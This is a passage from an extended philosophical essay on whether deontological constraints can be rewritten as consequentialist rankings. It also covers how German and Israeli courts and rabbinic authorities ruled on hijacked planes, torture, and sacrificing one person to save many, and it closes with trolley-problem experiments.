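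Bentham's Bulldog tests this reply with ten patients in a coma. Nine have a fatal disease, but nobody knows which nine. A medicine would cure them but kill the tenth, and the doctor can only give it to all ten or to none. Surely she should give it, although she knows she will kill somebody. An orthodox deontologist can't say this is permissible just because it is in everyone's interest, but may be able to appeal to double effect, because the tenth patient's death doesn't help to cure the others. In the bridge case, by contrast, the person's body is used to stop the trolley.

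Requiring actual consent would give the exception a different ground. If Aye, Bea and Cee all shout from their suitcases that you should push the lever, whoever falls has accepted the risk. If Bea shouts that you must not, the odds are the same but the exception no longer applies. Consent also helps to explain why you might push the well-oiled lever at noon. All three agree then, knowing that one of them will want to back out an hour later. They may think a better chance of survival is worth an hour of screaming.

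Huemer doubts that consent can solve his puzzle. Each prisoner might prefer that Mary turn both dials rather than neither, but consent only to the one that reduces his own pain. That would not be irrational, since neither deserves any torture. But Mary would then have to leave both prisoners in more pain than if she turned both dials.

The economist Bryan Caplan compared such a prisoner to someone who foolishly refuses a vaccination but whom we have no right to vaccinate by force. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, replied that we need someone's consent to harm him, but not to stop harming him. This reply is convincing if Mary can switch off a machine, but it less clearly covers the second dial, which helps A only by hurting B.

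## Whether any moral theory can be rewritten as consequentialist

Some consequentialists think deontologists could keep all their verdicts and still count as consequentialists. Under consequentialism, people should bring about the best outcome, but the theory leaves open which outcomes are best. If a moral code forbids breaking promises, a consequentialist can count a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome. James Dreier generalized this method by counting whatever a theory treats as relevant about an act as part of the act's consequences. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a theory.

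The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the view that an act is right if it obeys God's will, as expressed in the Ten Commandments. In the rewritten theory, lying is wrong because an outcome in which you lie ranks below one in which you break no commandment. Both theories forbid the same acts. If the recipe always works, even a code with no exceptions could be consequentialist.

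### Counting your own murders for more

In the hostage case, treating murder as worse than other deaths does not by itself justify refusing. If every murder is as bad as *w* deaths, letting the terrorists murder *n* hostages is as bad as *n* × *w* deaths and committing one murder yourself is as bad as *w* deaths, so you should comply whenever *n* is more than 1.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed in the early 1980s that the ranking of outcomes could differ from one person to another. Suppose you count a murder you commit as *w* deaths and a murder by anyone else as one. Refusing then counts as *n* deaths and complying as *w*. You must refuse if *n* is less than *w*, must comply if *n* is greater, and may do either if they are equal.

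Mark Schroeder explains in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) why each person needs a separate ranking of outcomes. Franz may not commit a murder to stop Hans and Jens from committing one each, and the same goes for Hans and for Jens. A single ranking would have to rank each man's murder as worse than the other two men's murders put together, which is impossible.

The weight *w* has the same effect as a threshold. The total weight rises with the number of victims, because killing two people counts as 2*w*, and a lesser wrong can have a smaller weight. A threshold deontologist who requires saving another 100 lives for each additional victim does the same arithmetic as a consequentialist who counts each of her own murders as 100 deaths.

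This consequentialist still differs from many threshold deontologists, who would permit the murder once *n* passes *w* but not require it. Theodore Sider suggested rewriting such permissions with two rankings, so that an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. He wanted to explain why you may give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache when your own headache is severe. Taking it yourself is better overall, but giving it away is better for everyone except you.

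Two rankings can also reproduce Cook's range, in which a murder is optional if it saves between 50 and 100 lives. One ranking counts your murder as 50 deaths and the other counts it as 100.

| Hostages | Better option if your murder counts as 50 | Better option if it counts as 100 | Murder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Forbidden |
| 70 | Murder | Refuse | Optional |
| 120 | Murder | Murder | Required |

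### From a large weight to an absolute ban

However large *w* is, enough hostages will outweigh it, so no finite weight can reproduce absolutism. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder describes giving infinite disvalue to one's own violations. This has the awkward results that committing two murders is no worse than committing one, since both are infinitely bad, and that a one-in-a-billion risk of murder is as bad as a certainty.

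Dreier's solution was to give lexical priority to avoiding the forbidden act. You first compare how many murders you would commit, and count other deaths only to break ties. Refusing then ranks above complying, even with four million hostages at stake, because it avoids committing a murder.

Under this ranking, you should still kill someone today if that is the only way to stop your own bomb from killing five people tomorrow. To forbid that killing, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person. Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* reports that Jennie Louise used such a ranking in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella* (2004). A murder you commit now can then rank as worse, relative to you now, than any number of murders you will have committed by tomorrow.

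The rewritten theory requires a strange view of value. Woodard, quoted by S. Andrew Schroeder, objects that it has to assign very different values to acts that are morally almost alike. At noon, for example, my lie has to matter far more than an identical lie I will tell at one o'clock, and at one o'clock the ranking reverses.

Some constraints can be captured by a ranking that doesn't change with time. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week but can't keep all three promises. It seems he should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two. But if David had made the promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should not break his own promise to Mark so that David could keep those two. A ranking that gives extra weight to Joe's own broken promises gets both cases right.

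### Theories that resist rewriting

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, set out to make rewriting as easy as possible. He required a ranking only to match a theory's verdicts, not to explain them or to help anyone decide what to do. He still insisted that consequentialists maximize one thing, "the good". On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds on which the right acts are always those that lead to the best available world. Brown proved that this is equivalent to meeting three conditions:

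- **Agent neutrality:** two people who face the same possible worlds get the same verdicts.
- **No dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is never right in any choice that includes *x*.

Constraints are not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world I violate someone's right and you violate nobody's, and in another it is the other way round. If we each had to choose between these worlds, a constraint would require us to choose different ones.

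A defender of Sen's approach could say that we all maximize the same thing, what is good relative to the person acting, just as two runners in a race both aim at winning. Brown replies that many different rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because its verdicts determine how each person should rank worlds but not how a world's value relative to me compares with its value relative to you. We could fill in those comparisons however we liked without changing any verdict. Brown would rather say that each person has a different thing to maximize. Sen's defenders can accept this if they give up the idea that consequentialists share a single goal.

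Codes with dilemmas are harder to rewrite, even with a separate ranking for each person. On Kramer's view, Melvin acts wrongly whether he tortures Miranda or leaves her to the thugs, but in an ordinary ranking one of his two options must be at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two replies. Dreier thinks theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so nobody needs to rewrite them. Martin Peterson would rank the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that another option always outranks the one you choose. But Melvin has only two options, so each would have to outrank the other.

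In Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance, people need only do well enough, and an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the only options are worth 80 and 100, both are right. If an option worth 120 is added, the option worth 80 becomes wrong, but the option worth 100 is still right.

Threshold deontology with an optional range has the same problem. Suppose there are 71 hostages, and you can refuse to act, murder someone to free all 71, or murder the same person to free only 70. You may refuse, but you may not murder to free only 70, because the same murder could save one more person. If you can't free all 71, murdering to free 70 becomes permissible. A single ranking can't match this, because refusing would have to be better than murdering to free 70 in the first choice and no better in the second. Two rankings can match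 it, but then the theory no longer tells you to maximize a single thing.

Brown thinks these failures are good news for consequentialists, because a theory that could be made to fit every moral view would have no content of its own.

### What "better relative to me" means

Consequentialism is appealing largely because it is hard to see how bringing about the best outcome could be wrong. The same thought underlies the paradox of deontology. Mark Schroeder doubts that a theory rewritten as consequentialist keeps this appeal and avoids the paradox, although it seems to do both.

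He points out that "good relative to me" can't mean "good for me", because keeping a promise may leave me much worse off. It can't mean "good overall" either, because the phrase is meant to let me refuse to do something even when more people will die as a result. If it just names whatever ranking produces the right verdicts, any other name would do. He invents a rival theory, Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which everyone should bring about the most of what is "orange-relative-to" them. This theory differs from the rewritten one only in a word, yet nobody finds it compelling.

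Portmore answers that the ranking reflects what a person ought to prefer. We can often judge this separately from anyone's duties. Suppose two groups of people are drowning, my daughter is in the smaller one, and Sergio can save only one group. I should want him to save my daughter's group, even if I think he ought to save the larger one.

The answer is less convincing for murder. I should prefer not to murder anyone, but perhaps only because murder is wrong. W. D. Ross similarly argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. A ranking that depends on prior judgments of right and wrong can match those judgments but can't explain them, and Hurley compares such a ranking to a fifth wheel.

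### Translating in the other direction

Hurley also points out that consequentialist theories can be translated into non-consequentialist ones. A utilitarian counts happiness as a feature that makes outcomes better. We could instead count it as a reason that makes actions better, and tell people to do whatever the best reasons support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory. We say that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, and that it does so exactly when it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

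Being able to rewrite a deontological theory as a consequentialist one is no more evidence for consequentialism than the reverse translation is evidence for Kant's theory. Dreier accepts that translation works in both directions and concludes that theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, objects that matching results do not make two theories equivalent. For centuries, Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the stars equally well but explained them differently. Schuessler thinks deontologists can value everyone's truthfulness equally and still hold each person accountable mainly for her own. On this view, someone who refuses to tell a lie that would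 prevent two other people from lying need not think that her own lie would be a worse event.

We can often tell two grounds for a moral view apart by asking what would change someone's mind. Imagine a utilitarian and a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximize happiness. They agree about every act. If both became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, the believer would have to conclude that doing so was right, but the utilitarian would not.

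Lazar rewrites his deontological theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory when people are unsure of the facts. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why acts are right or wrong.

### Portmore's Kantian version

Some critics argue that a consequentialist's constraint can only be about keeping one's own hands clean, when it should be about the victim. Stephen Emet argues in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that if value grounds all our reasons for action, there are no such constraints. Portmore's "Kantsequentialism", which he develops in *Consequentializing Constraints*, is meant to answer them. It builds a constraint in four steps:

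1. People have value in themselves, so we owe them respect.
2. Respecting people requires us to aim not to treat anyone merely as a means.
3. We should therefore usually prefer outcomes in which we do not now treat someone this way.
4. An act is wrong if we ought to prefer the outcome of some alternative.

To show that this is not a concern for clean hands, Portmore imagines that you have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then get just enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. If you cared most about not being a murderer, you would save Valentino. Portmore thinks you should save the two, because you have already treated Valentino as a means and saving him can't change that. The same reasoning explains why you may not kill someone to stop a bomb you have already planted.

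Portmore accepts that lexical priority would make the ban absolute, but on his own view you might be permitted to murder one person to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens of your own. He also thinks his theory is simpler than a list of exceptions. You may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so will save someone's limb, because saving limbs is an aim you should have anyway, so the theory needs no separate clause about limbs.

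Portmore calls his theory consequentialist because its ranking of outcomes determines which acts are right. But the ranking comes from a duty to respect people, so results do not ultimately justify the constraint. He allows that other philosophers may define consequentialism in a way that excludes his view. If consequentialism requires results to be the ultimate justification, his theory is consequentialist only in structure, because its foundation is Kantian.

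### The collapse of rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists have the opposite difficulty. They justify rules by their results and hope to reach verdicts close to the deontologist's, but critics argue that their rules will reduce to a command to judge each act by its results.

David Lyons developed the argument in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose the best simple rule is to keep your promises, and you find a case in which breaking one would do more good. If everyone followed a rule with an exception for cases of that kind, the results would be better. The same is true of the next such case, and so on, until the rule requires exactly the acts that have the best results.

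In a 1956 article, the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule consequentialists of "rule worship" if they refuse to add the exceptions, because they keep to a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. He later argued that an adequate set of rules would contain only one rule, to maximize probable benefit.

Lyons's argument works if we judge rules by the results of everyone following them perfectly. Brad Hooker, the best-known recent defender of rule consequentialism, instead asks in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) which code would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. Those results include the burden of teaching the code. People make mistakes and are tempted to cheat, and a code with thousands of exceptions would be very hard to learn.

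An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop the collapse. Suppose that in each generation 100 people could each save two lives by committing a murder, and one person could save 1,000. Suppose also that an exception for either case would lead 300 people to misjudge their situation and kill somebody without saving anyone.

| Exception | Lives gained when people use it correctly | Lives lost to mistakes | Net effect |
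|---|---|---|---|
| Murder to save two | 100 × (2 − 1) = 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Murder to save 1,000 | 1 × (1,000 − 1) = 999 | 300 | +699 |

If nobody made mistakes, both exceptions would belong in the code, as Lyons argued. When people do make mistakes, only the larger exception belongs. The code therefore forbids 100 murders that would each have saved a life on balance, so it gives different verdicts from a theory that evaluates each act separately.

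Smart could still ask why someone who knows that hers is one of the 100 genuine cases should let two people die. Hooker answers that rule consequentialists need not start from a commitment to maximizing the good. He defends the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions and gives them a single explanation. This defense makes it consistent to obey the rule, but gives up the idea that bringing about the best outcome can never be wrong. Foot thought this idea was what made utilitarianism so compelling, and that moving to rules was an unsatisfactory way to escape its implications.

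### Hooker's rule about disasters

Hooker's ideal code includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules. Without it, his theory could require someone to keep a promise even when breaking it would save a city from fire. Critics ask whether this rule brings back the case-by-case calculation that the other rules were supposed to replace.

Hooker's exception for preventing disasters would turn his moral code back into act-consequentialism if any loss counted as a disaster. Hooker uses "disaster" to mean something much worse than a slightly less good outcome, so his code still forbids breaking a promise for a small gain. But he does not say exactly when a loss becomes a disaster, and critics object that the theory needs an exact point.

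Rule consequentialists at least have a way to look for the threshold. In the example above, if each generation has one genuine opportunity and 300 mistakes, an exception does more good than harm only if the murder saves at least 302 people. If better education cut the mistakes to 150, the figure would fall to 152. Ellis found this kind of reason for a threshold in the case of speed limits but could not find one for murder. It has the drawback he predicted, since the threshold now depends on how reliable people are and not on what murder does to its victim.

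Leonard Kahn argued in *Rule Consequentialism and Disasters* (2013) that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster clause, so vagueness about disasters is no special reason to reject Hooker's rule consequentialism. This is a fair answer to threshold deontologists. A strict absolutist would reject the premise, because her theory has no such clause.

Another difficulty is that some disasters never end. Millions of people are desperately poor, and a duty to prevent disaster could take up a person's whole life. Hooker limits this with a separate rule about helping people in need. It requires sacrifices that are significant when added up over a lifetime, but not another sacrifice every time someone needs help. A critic can still ask why people may not steal from the rich every day to feed the hungry. Hooker could reply that a code permitting this would make everyone's property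 insecure, which again appeals to the consequences of people accepting the code.

### Three codes with the same limit

Suppose three people each refuse to murder one person to save fewer than 100 hostages, and each would do it to save more.

| | How she normally decides | Why her limit is 100 | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold deontologist | Obeys the ban unless a catastrophe threatens | The hostages' claims then outweigh the victim's | An argument that she has misjudged their claims |
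| Consequentialist with her own ranking | Compares outcomes, or uses rules of thumb | She ought to disprefer her own murder as much as 100 deaths | An argument that she ought to prefer something else |
| Follower of Hooker's code | Follows the rules she has learned | Teaching people this limit has the best expected results | Evidence that people make more or fewer mistakes |

We couldn't tell the three apart by watching how they act in hostage crises. But if researchers discovered that people misjudge emergencies far more often than previously thought, the follower of Hooker's code would have a reason to raise her limit. The other two would need to be more careful about the facts, but they wouldn't need to change how many lives they require.

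Because the two theories share a limit, they also share some problems. Alexander argues that it is absurd that one more person beside the bomb could make it permissible to torture the terrorist's mother. If that is right, the objection also applies to a consequentialist whose ranking copies that verdict, even if the consequentialist explains it differently.

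## What courts, religious law and ordinary people do in extreme cases

Judges and rabbis publish the reasons for their decisions, while watching people act in a crisis doesn't reveal why they acted. Some judges and rabbis have ruled on cases very close to the ones philosophers invented, including one where the ruling determined which of two groups of trapped people lived.

### Hijacked aircraft in Germany

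In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour they realized that he was confused and acting alone. Once he had made the call, he landed and let them arrest him.

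After this scare and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. One clause let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The order had to come from the defence minister or a deputy in the cabinet, and only after the air force had tried to warn and divert the aircraft. Six people who often flew complained that the clause allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

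The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the clause void. The German constitution lets parliament limit the right to life but makes human dignity inviolable. The judges held that the state violates a person's dignity if it treats him as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can do nothing to escape. If the state shot them down, it would kill them "as a means to save others" and decide by itself whether they should live.

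This ruling is stricter than the doctrine of double effect. The air force would shoot down the plane even if it were empty, so it does not need the passengers' deaths to save anyone, and a defender of double effect might allow the shot if enough people on the ground were in danger. The phrase "as a means" therefore fits the case badly. The judges also gave a stronger reason, which is that the state owes these passengers protection too and would be killing them instead.

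The government's supporters had a good argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. If the hijackers were going to crash the plane within minutes, shooting it down would shorten the passengers' lives only by minutes and save everyone below. The Court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had testified that interceptor crews learn very little about what is happening on board, even in perfect weather, and the passengers might do something that made the shot unnecessary.

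Better information would remove this second answer, which may worry an absolutist, but the uncertainty only strengthens a conclusion that the judges had already reached from dignity. The Court called it inconceivable that a statute could authorize the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist".

The German judges also dismissed the idea that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down if hijackers seize it, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". Donagan had relied on an agreement the trapped explorers would have made if they had thought about it, whereas the judges asked what passengers had actually accepted.

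The Court's reasoning changed when only the attackers were on board. The state could then shoot the plane down if doing so might save lives, nothing milder would work as well, and the harm was not out of proportion to the good. The attackers could save themselves at any time by turning away, and the Court thought that holding them responsible for their choices respected them as persons. Their responsibility also made the interference with their right to life less serious. This exception resembles forfeiture, because results matter only after the attackers have made themselves liable. Whoever gave the order would still have to consider the people the wreckage might hit.

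The government could not use even this exception, because the Court found that the federal parliament had no power to let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency. The Court therefore struck down the whole clause.

The consequences therefore did not change the Court's ruling on the passengers. It based that ruling on the dignity of the people on board, and never asked how many people were on the plane or in the building it was heading for. But it left open whether a person might have to give up his life if an attack threatened to destroy the state and its legal order. The hijackings covered by the Act did not pose that threat. The Court also left open how a criminal court should treat someone who shot down the plane anyway.

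### A pilot on trial in the theatre

The German lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach took up the second question in his play *Terror*, which opened in Berlin in 2015. A hijacked plane is heading for a packed football stadium. A fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots it down, killing the 164 people on board. He stands trial for murder, and at the end the audience votes on whether he is guilty.

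The Lyric, a London theatre that staged the play in 2017, published the vote totals so far in *Guilty. Not Guilty. What's already been decided…* Of 330,861 spectators worldwide, 201,705 (61%) had voted not guilty and 129,156 guilty. In the Goethe-Institut's *Interview with the author Ferdinand von Schirach*, the playwright said the vote was almost always about 60 to 40 for acquittal. This did not surprise him, because he thought people choose the lesser evil everywhere in ordinary life. He was more surprised that 40% accepted the prosecutor's complicated arguments.

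A German legal study, *Ferdinand von Schirach – "Terror"*, finds a gap between most spectators' moral intuition and the verdict a real court would probably reach. The spectators may still accept the constitutional judgment, because the Constitutional Court decided what parliament may authorize in advance, while they decide whether to convict one man afterwards. A spectator could think the pilot did wrong and still not want to call him a murderer.

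The vote also doesn't show whether spectators are consequentialists or threshold deontologists, since both would probably acquit the pilot when a whole stadium is in danger. A theatre could learn more by changing the script so that the plane is heading for a hall with 200 people in it. A spectator who only counted lives would still acquit the pilot, while most threshold deontologists would convict him.

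### The interrogator's defence in Israel

The Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999) dealt more directly with the difference between permission beforehand and acquittal afterwards. The General Security Service was interrogating terrorism suspects under directives that allowed "moderate physical pressure", which the Landau Commission had defended in 1987. The harshest method was to shake a suspect's upper body so that his head swung back and forth. One man had died after being shaken. Interrogators also tied suspects to low chairs that tilted forward, put sacks over their heads and played loud music for hours.

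The state replied that these methods prevented attacks. Between January 1996 and May 1998, terrorists had killed 121 people in Israel and injured 707. The judges asked the petitioners about a case in which a bomb will soon go off and only the prisoner knows where it is. Some said that interrogators must not use force even then, whatever the consequences. Others were willing to suppose that force might be acceptable in that case, but they too asked the Court for a complete ban, because interrogators also used force when there was no such bomb.

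The state relied on a defence in Israeli criminal law called *necessity*. A person is not criminally liable for an act that is immediately necessary to save someone from a substantial danger of serious harm, if there is no other way to do it. The state argued in three steps:

1. Using force to find a ticking bomb is not a crime, because the necessity defence covers it.
2. It is the lesser evil, so society should want interrogators to do it.
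3. Their superiors may therefore tell them in advance when to do it.

The Court rejected the third step. Its president, Aharon Barak, wrote that necessity applies to an individual improvising in an unpredictable emergency, while directives are plans for situations that are expected to recur. He reasoned that freeing a person from punishment does not authorize him to violate somebody's rights. He also called the prohibitions on torture and on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment "absolute", with no exceptions and no room for balancing.

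Yet in the same judgment, the court accepted that an interrogator who used force to save lives might escape conviction by pleading necessity. This defence could apply even if the bomb was set to go off in a few weeks, as long as it was certain to explode and nobody could stop it in any other way.

Results therefore had no place in the rules for interrogations, but they could still determine whether an interrogator went to prison. This is close to Kramer's view that a court should acquit Melvin although he wronged Miranda. But the Court did not say that an interrogator in such a case would have made the best choice.

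The two questions are hard to keep apart in practice. The Court allowed the Attorney-General to publish guidelines on when interrogators who claim necessity will not stand trial. An interrogator who has read the guidelines will know roughly what he can do without being punished, as he did under the old directives.

Barak's "absolute" is also weaker than Anscombe's. He left parliament free to authorize physical means by statute, as long as the law had a proper purpose and restricted the suspect's liberty no more than necessary. He took no position on whether parliament should do so, a question that an absolutist about torture could not leave to a vote.

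Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but could not accept that the state should be helpless in a ticking-bomb emergency. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which the Attorney-General could approve exceptional methods in individual cases. He based this on the state's right to defend itself and its citizens. That right might justify force against the person who planted the bomb, since he is still part of the threat, but it is harder to extend to his mother or to a prisoner whom the police arrested by mistake.

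The Court admitted that its decision could make terrorism harder to fight. Barak wrote that a democracy must sometimes "fight with one hand tied behind its back", but that the rule of law and individual liberty strengthen it in the end. The ruling doesn't depend on this prediction, though a consequentialist could accept it as a reason for the ruling. The Court's legal ground was that no statute gave interrogators the power they claimed.

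### Handing over one person to save the rest

Rabbis were discussing a version of the hostage case about 1,700 years before Ellis. The Jerusalem Talmud (tractate Terumot 8:4) quotes a rule from the Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic teachings. If gentiles threaten to kill a whole group of Jewish travellers unless they hand over one person to be killed, the travellers must refuse, even if all of them die. The rule sets no group size above which this changes.

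Just before this, the rabbis discuss a traveller carrying loaves that belong to the priests and must stay ritually pure. Somebody threatens to defile them all unless he gives one up. Rabbi Eliezer says that he should let the man defile them all, while Rabbi Joshua says that he may put one loaf down on a rock. The next case is about women whose attackers threaten to rape all of them unless they surrender one. Everyone agrees that they must not, including Rabbi Joshua, who allowed the traveller to give up one loaf to save the rest.

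The Tosefta makes an exception if the attackers name the person they want, "like Sheba ben Bikhri". In the second book of Samuel, Sheba rebels against King David and takes refuge in a town, which David's general Joab besieges. The townspeople cut off Sheba's head and throw it to Joab, who leaves. Two third-century rabbis disagreed about how far this precedent goes. Shimon ben Lakish held that the named person must deserve death, as Sheba did. Yohanan held that it was enough for the attackers to name him.

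| Whom the attackers demand | Ben Lakish | Yohanan | Someone who only counts lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the group | Refuse | Refuse | Surrender one |
| A named person who deserves death | Surrender him | Surrender him | Surrender him |
| A named person who does not | Refuse | Surrender him | Surrender him |

Maimonides, the medieval codifier of Jewish law, followed Ben Lakish, whose exception works like forfeiture because it covers only people who have lost their protection through their own crimes.

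Efrayim haKohen, a seventeenth-century rabbi from Vilna, thought that Yohanan's exception allows the group to surrender the named man because he will die whether or not they do. He rejected the explanation that the exception is meant to save the greater number, although it looks more like a decision of that kind. The medieval commentator Rashi had given the same reason as haKohen for Sheba's death. He wrote that if Sheba would have survived the siege, the townspeople would not have been allowed to hand him over, even if all of them were going to die. Someone who only counted lives would have surrendered Sheba whether or not he would have survived.

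The fact that the victim will die anyway cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the attackers demand any one of the travellers, all of them will die if they refuse, and the rule still forbids them to choose one. If the attackers name a victim, the group does not have to pick him. In a group of ten, drawing lots would cut each person's risk of death from certainty to one in ten, so ex-ante deontology would recommend it, but the Tosefta has no exception for lots.

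The Talmud follows the rule with a story about applying it. The government wanted a man called Ulla bar Qoshav, who fled to Rabbi Joshua ben Levi in the town of Lydda. Soldiers surrounded the town and threatened to destroy it. Joshua persuaded Ulla to let himself be handed over. The prophet Elijah, who had often appeared to Joshua, stopped coming. After Joshua had fasted many times, Elijah returned and asked whether he should appear to informers. When Joshua protested that he had followed the rule, Elijah asked, "Is that a statement for the pious?"

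Joshua had broken no law, but Elijah still reproached him for relying on what the law permitted. Johnson thought someone who justifiably kills an innocent person owes the victim a special kind of remorse. Elijah's rebuke is harsher, because he seems to think a better man would not have used the permission at all.

### Deflecting an arrow

Avraham Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century rabbi known as the Hazon Ish, asked whether a bystander may deflect an arrow that is about to kill several people if it will then kill one person who was in no danger. In *Self Driving Cars*, a series of essays, the American rabbi Chaim Jachter passes on a report that the question came from a taxi driver in Haifa. The driver's brakes had failed on a hill, and he had steered away from a group of people and killed one person instead. If the report is right, the driver faced Foot's tram problem before she published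 it.

The Hazon Ish saw reasons on both sides. Handing a person over to killers is a cruel act, and it saves the others only because of the killers' threat. Deflecting an arrow is by its nature an act of rescue, and it kills only because someone happens to be on the other side. Many philosophers give a similar explanation for turning the trolley. But a person who deflects the arrow kills with his own hands, while one who surrenders a victim leaves the killing to others. The Hazon Ish suggested that perhaps we should try to lose as few lives as possible, but he left the question undecided.

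Eliezer Waldenberg, a later authority in Jerusalem, ruled against deflecting. He relied on the Talmud's ruling that a man forced to choose between killing someone and dying must let himself die, because he can't know that his own blood is redder than the other person's. Waldenberg concluded that we must not act when we can't tell whose life matters more, even if there are more people on one side.

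Under this principle, much depends on what will happen if nobody acts. Jachter imagines a driver who will either hit and kill a pedestrian or run off the road and die. If the road is straight, he is allowed to keep going and hit the pedestrian. If it curves, he must not turn the wheel towards the pedestrian, so he has to leave the road.

Another rabbi, Asher Weiss, doubted that calling a killing an act of rescue makes it permissible. But he considered whether a bystander could place a shield over the group, so that the arrow bounced off and killed the other person. The bystander would then cause the death only indirectly. Weiss thought the question needed more study. Katz would see it as a search for a permitted way to reach the same result.

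One such ruling was needed in a real emergency in the early 1980s, when a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. Rescuers could save the larger group of survivors, on the lower floors, only by destroying the upper floors and killing the smaller group there. The police asked Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli, who answered that the rescuers must not kill anyone who would otherwise live, even indirectly, to save any number of others. They rescued the smaller group and did not reach the people on the lower floors in time.

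Yisraeli's ruling is hard to reconcile with the claim that absolute rules give way in real emergencies. Although he knew that more people would probably die, he did not look for an exception.

Under the usual explanation of these rulings, consequences still matter in some cases. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine, argued that the greater value of many lives over one is only a common-sense estimate, since this one person might be worth as much as all the others together. Jewish courts may not sentence anyone to death based on an estimate, so nobody may kill based on one either. When no killing is involved, Kook allowed people to rely on the estimate and rescue the larger group. The captain who sailed to the rock with more people on it but would not drown his deckhand acted in the same way.

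Kook's argument for the ban is partly consequentialist, since he seems to assume that the worth of the lives at stake would matter if we could measure it reliably. A stricter absolutist would say that we may not kill the one person even if we knew that the others were worth more. But Kook did not expect anyone ever to be able to measure this, so the difference would not affect his verdicts.

Kook treated the rescue of the whole Jewish people differently. He held that an individual must give up his life for it, under a court's power to depart from the normal law in an emergency. Jachter makes a similar exception later in *Self Driving Cars* (2021). The American rabbi J. David Bleich had concluded that it would have been forbidden to shoot down the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September, because even the last minutes of the passengers' lives had full protection. Jachter objects that the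 attack threatened the country and not just the people in the building, and that governments may sacrifice some of their citizens to save the nation in a war. He would even allow a nation to kill enemy civilians if it had no other way to save itself, and he gives the example of the bombing of Hiroshima, which Anscombe regarded as murder.

The exception for saving a nation most resembles a return to weighing results. It applies because the loss would be so great, even if the victim is innocent, does not consent and would otherwise live. But it does not simply count lives. Kook distinguished between rescuing many individuals and rescuing a nation, so a small nation would qualify while a very large number of strangers might not. The German judges made a similar distinction when they treated attacks on the existence of the state separately.

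Bleich makes a different kind of exception, for people who act in advance. Jachter's *Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that Bleich thinks a driver about to hit five people must not swerve into one, but that someone may program a self-driving car to preserve more lives. The courts in Germany and Israel, by contrast, were stricter about planning than about acting. They refused to let officials authorize the forbidden act beforehand, but left open whether a person who did it in an emergency deserved punishment.

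Each approach has some merit. A programmer doesn't know who will be in front of the car, so her choice might improve everyone's prospects, as pushing the lever does when no one can see who is in which suitcase. A government that writes rules for torture or for shooting down planes doesn't know who the victims will be either. But it also gives officials a power they can misuse, and lets every citizen know that the state is prepared to kill or torture him.

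### Experiments on rules and catastrophes

Psychologists have asked ordinary people, who lack the years of training in rules that rabbis and judges have, about trolley cases. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, found that 81% of participants would turn the trolley onto the side track but only 51% would push the man off the footbridge. People in all 42 countries accepted turning the trolley more readily than pushing the man. Thomson had reported that everyone she asked condemned pushing him, so her sample was not typical.

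One explanation is that pushing someone to his death is more upsetting. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon tested this in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006) by replacing the people with teacups. In one story, a mother forbids her son to break any of her cups. His toy train is about to run into five of them, and he diverts it to a side track, where it breaks one. In the other, a girl under the same rule saves five cups from a toy truck by throwing a sixth cup at it. Participants were more likely to say the girl had broken the rule. Hardly anyone is horrified by a broken teacup, so people seem to distinguish the two cases partly by how they understand the rule.

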